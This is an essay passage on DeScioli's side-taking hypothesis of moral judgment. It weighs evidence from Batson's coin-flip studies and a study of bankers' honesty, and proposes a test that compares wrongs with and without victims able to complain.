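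If this is what moral judgment evolved to do, a gap between judgment and conduct is unsurprising. The theory predicts that people will be quick to judge others and slower to apply the same judgment to themselves, unless someone might find out and take sides against them. The shopper who blames her friend for serving chicken and then buys some herself fits this prediction.

Freethought Blogs' *The side-taking hypothesis* (2014) quotes DeScioli's evidence that children who have learned to judge lying and stealing wrong still lie and steal, and that people mostly want to appear moral rather than follow their own judgments. The evidence about children is weak, because judging stealing wrong could make them steal much less often without stopping them. The claim about appearances fits some of Batson's participants, who flipped a coin when the stranger would hear about it but still ended up with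 the better task.

DeScioli's theory that conscience evolved to avoid punishment fits some other results badly. In the original study of bankers, those who hadn't been thinking about work were almost perfectly honest about their coin tosses, though nobody could have caught any of them lying. DeScioli treats altruism as separate from morality in Center for Humans and Nature's *Morality*, but altruism doesn't obviously explain their honesty either, since it helped no one in particular. He could reply that secrets often get out, so such a conscience should be cautious even in private. But if the theory can explain private honesty as easily as private cheating, neither is much of a test of it.

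A better test would compare two equally harmful wrongs, only one of which has a victim who could complain and win supporters. If conscience is a defence against condemnation, we would expect people to keep to their standards more closely when the victim could do this. Those standards would then protect chickens less, because chickens can't accuse anyone.

Even if the side-taking account is correct, it doesn't establish which moral theory is true, any more than the evolution of counting establishes which theorems are. It does suggest a different reason people might find a theory hard to live with: bystanders couldn't use it to agree on whom to support. Juan did wrong by Railton's criterion when he visited his wife instead of helping to pay for a well, but it's hard to imagine his neighbours taking the village's side against him.
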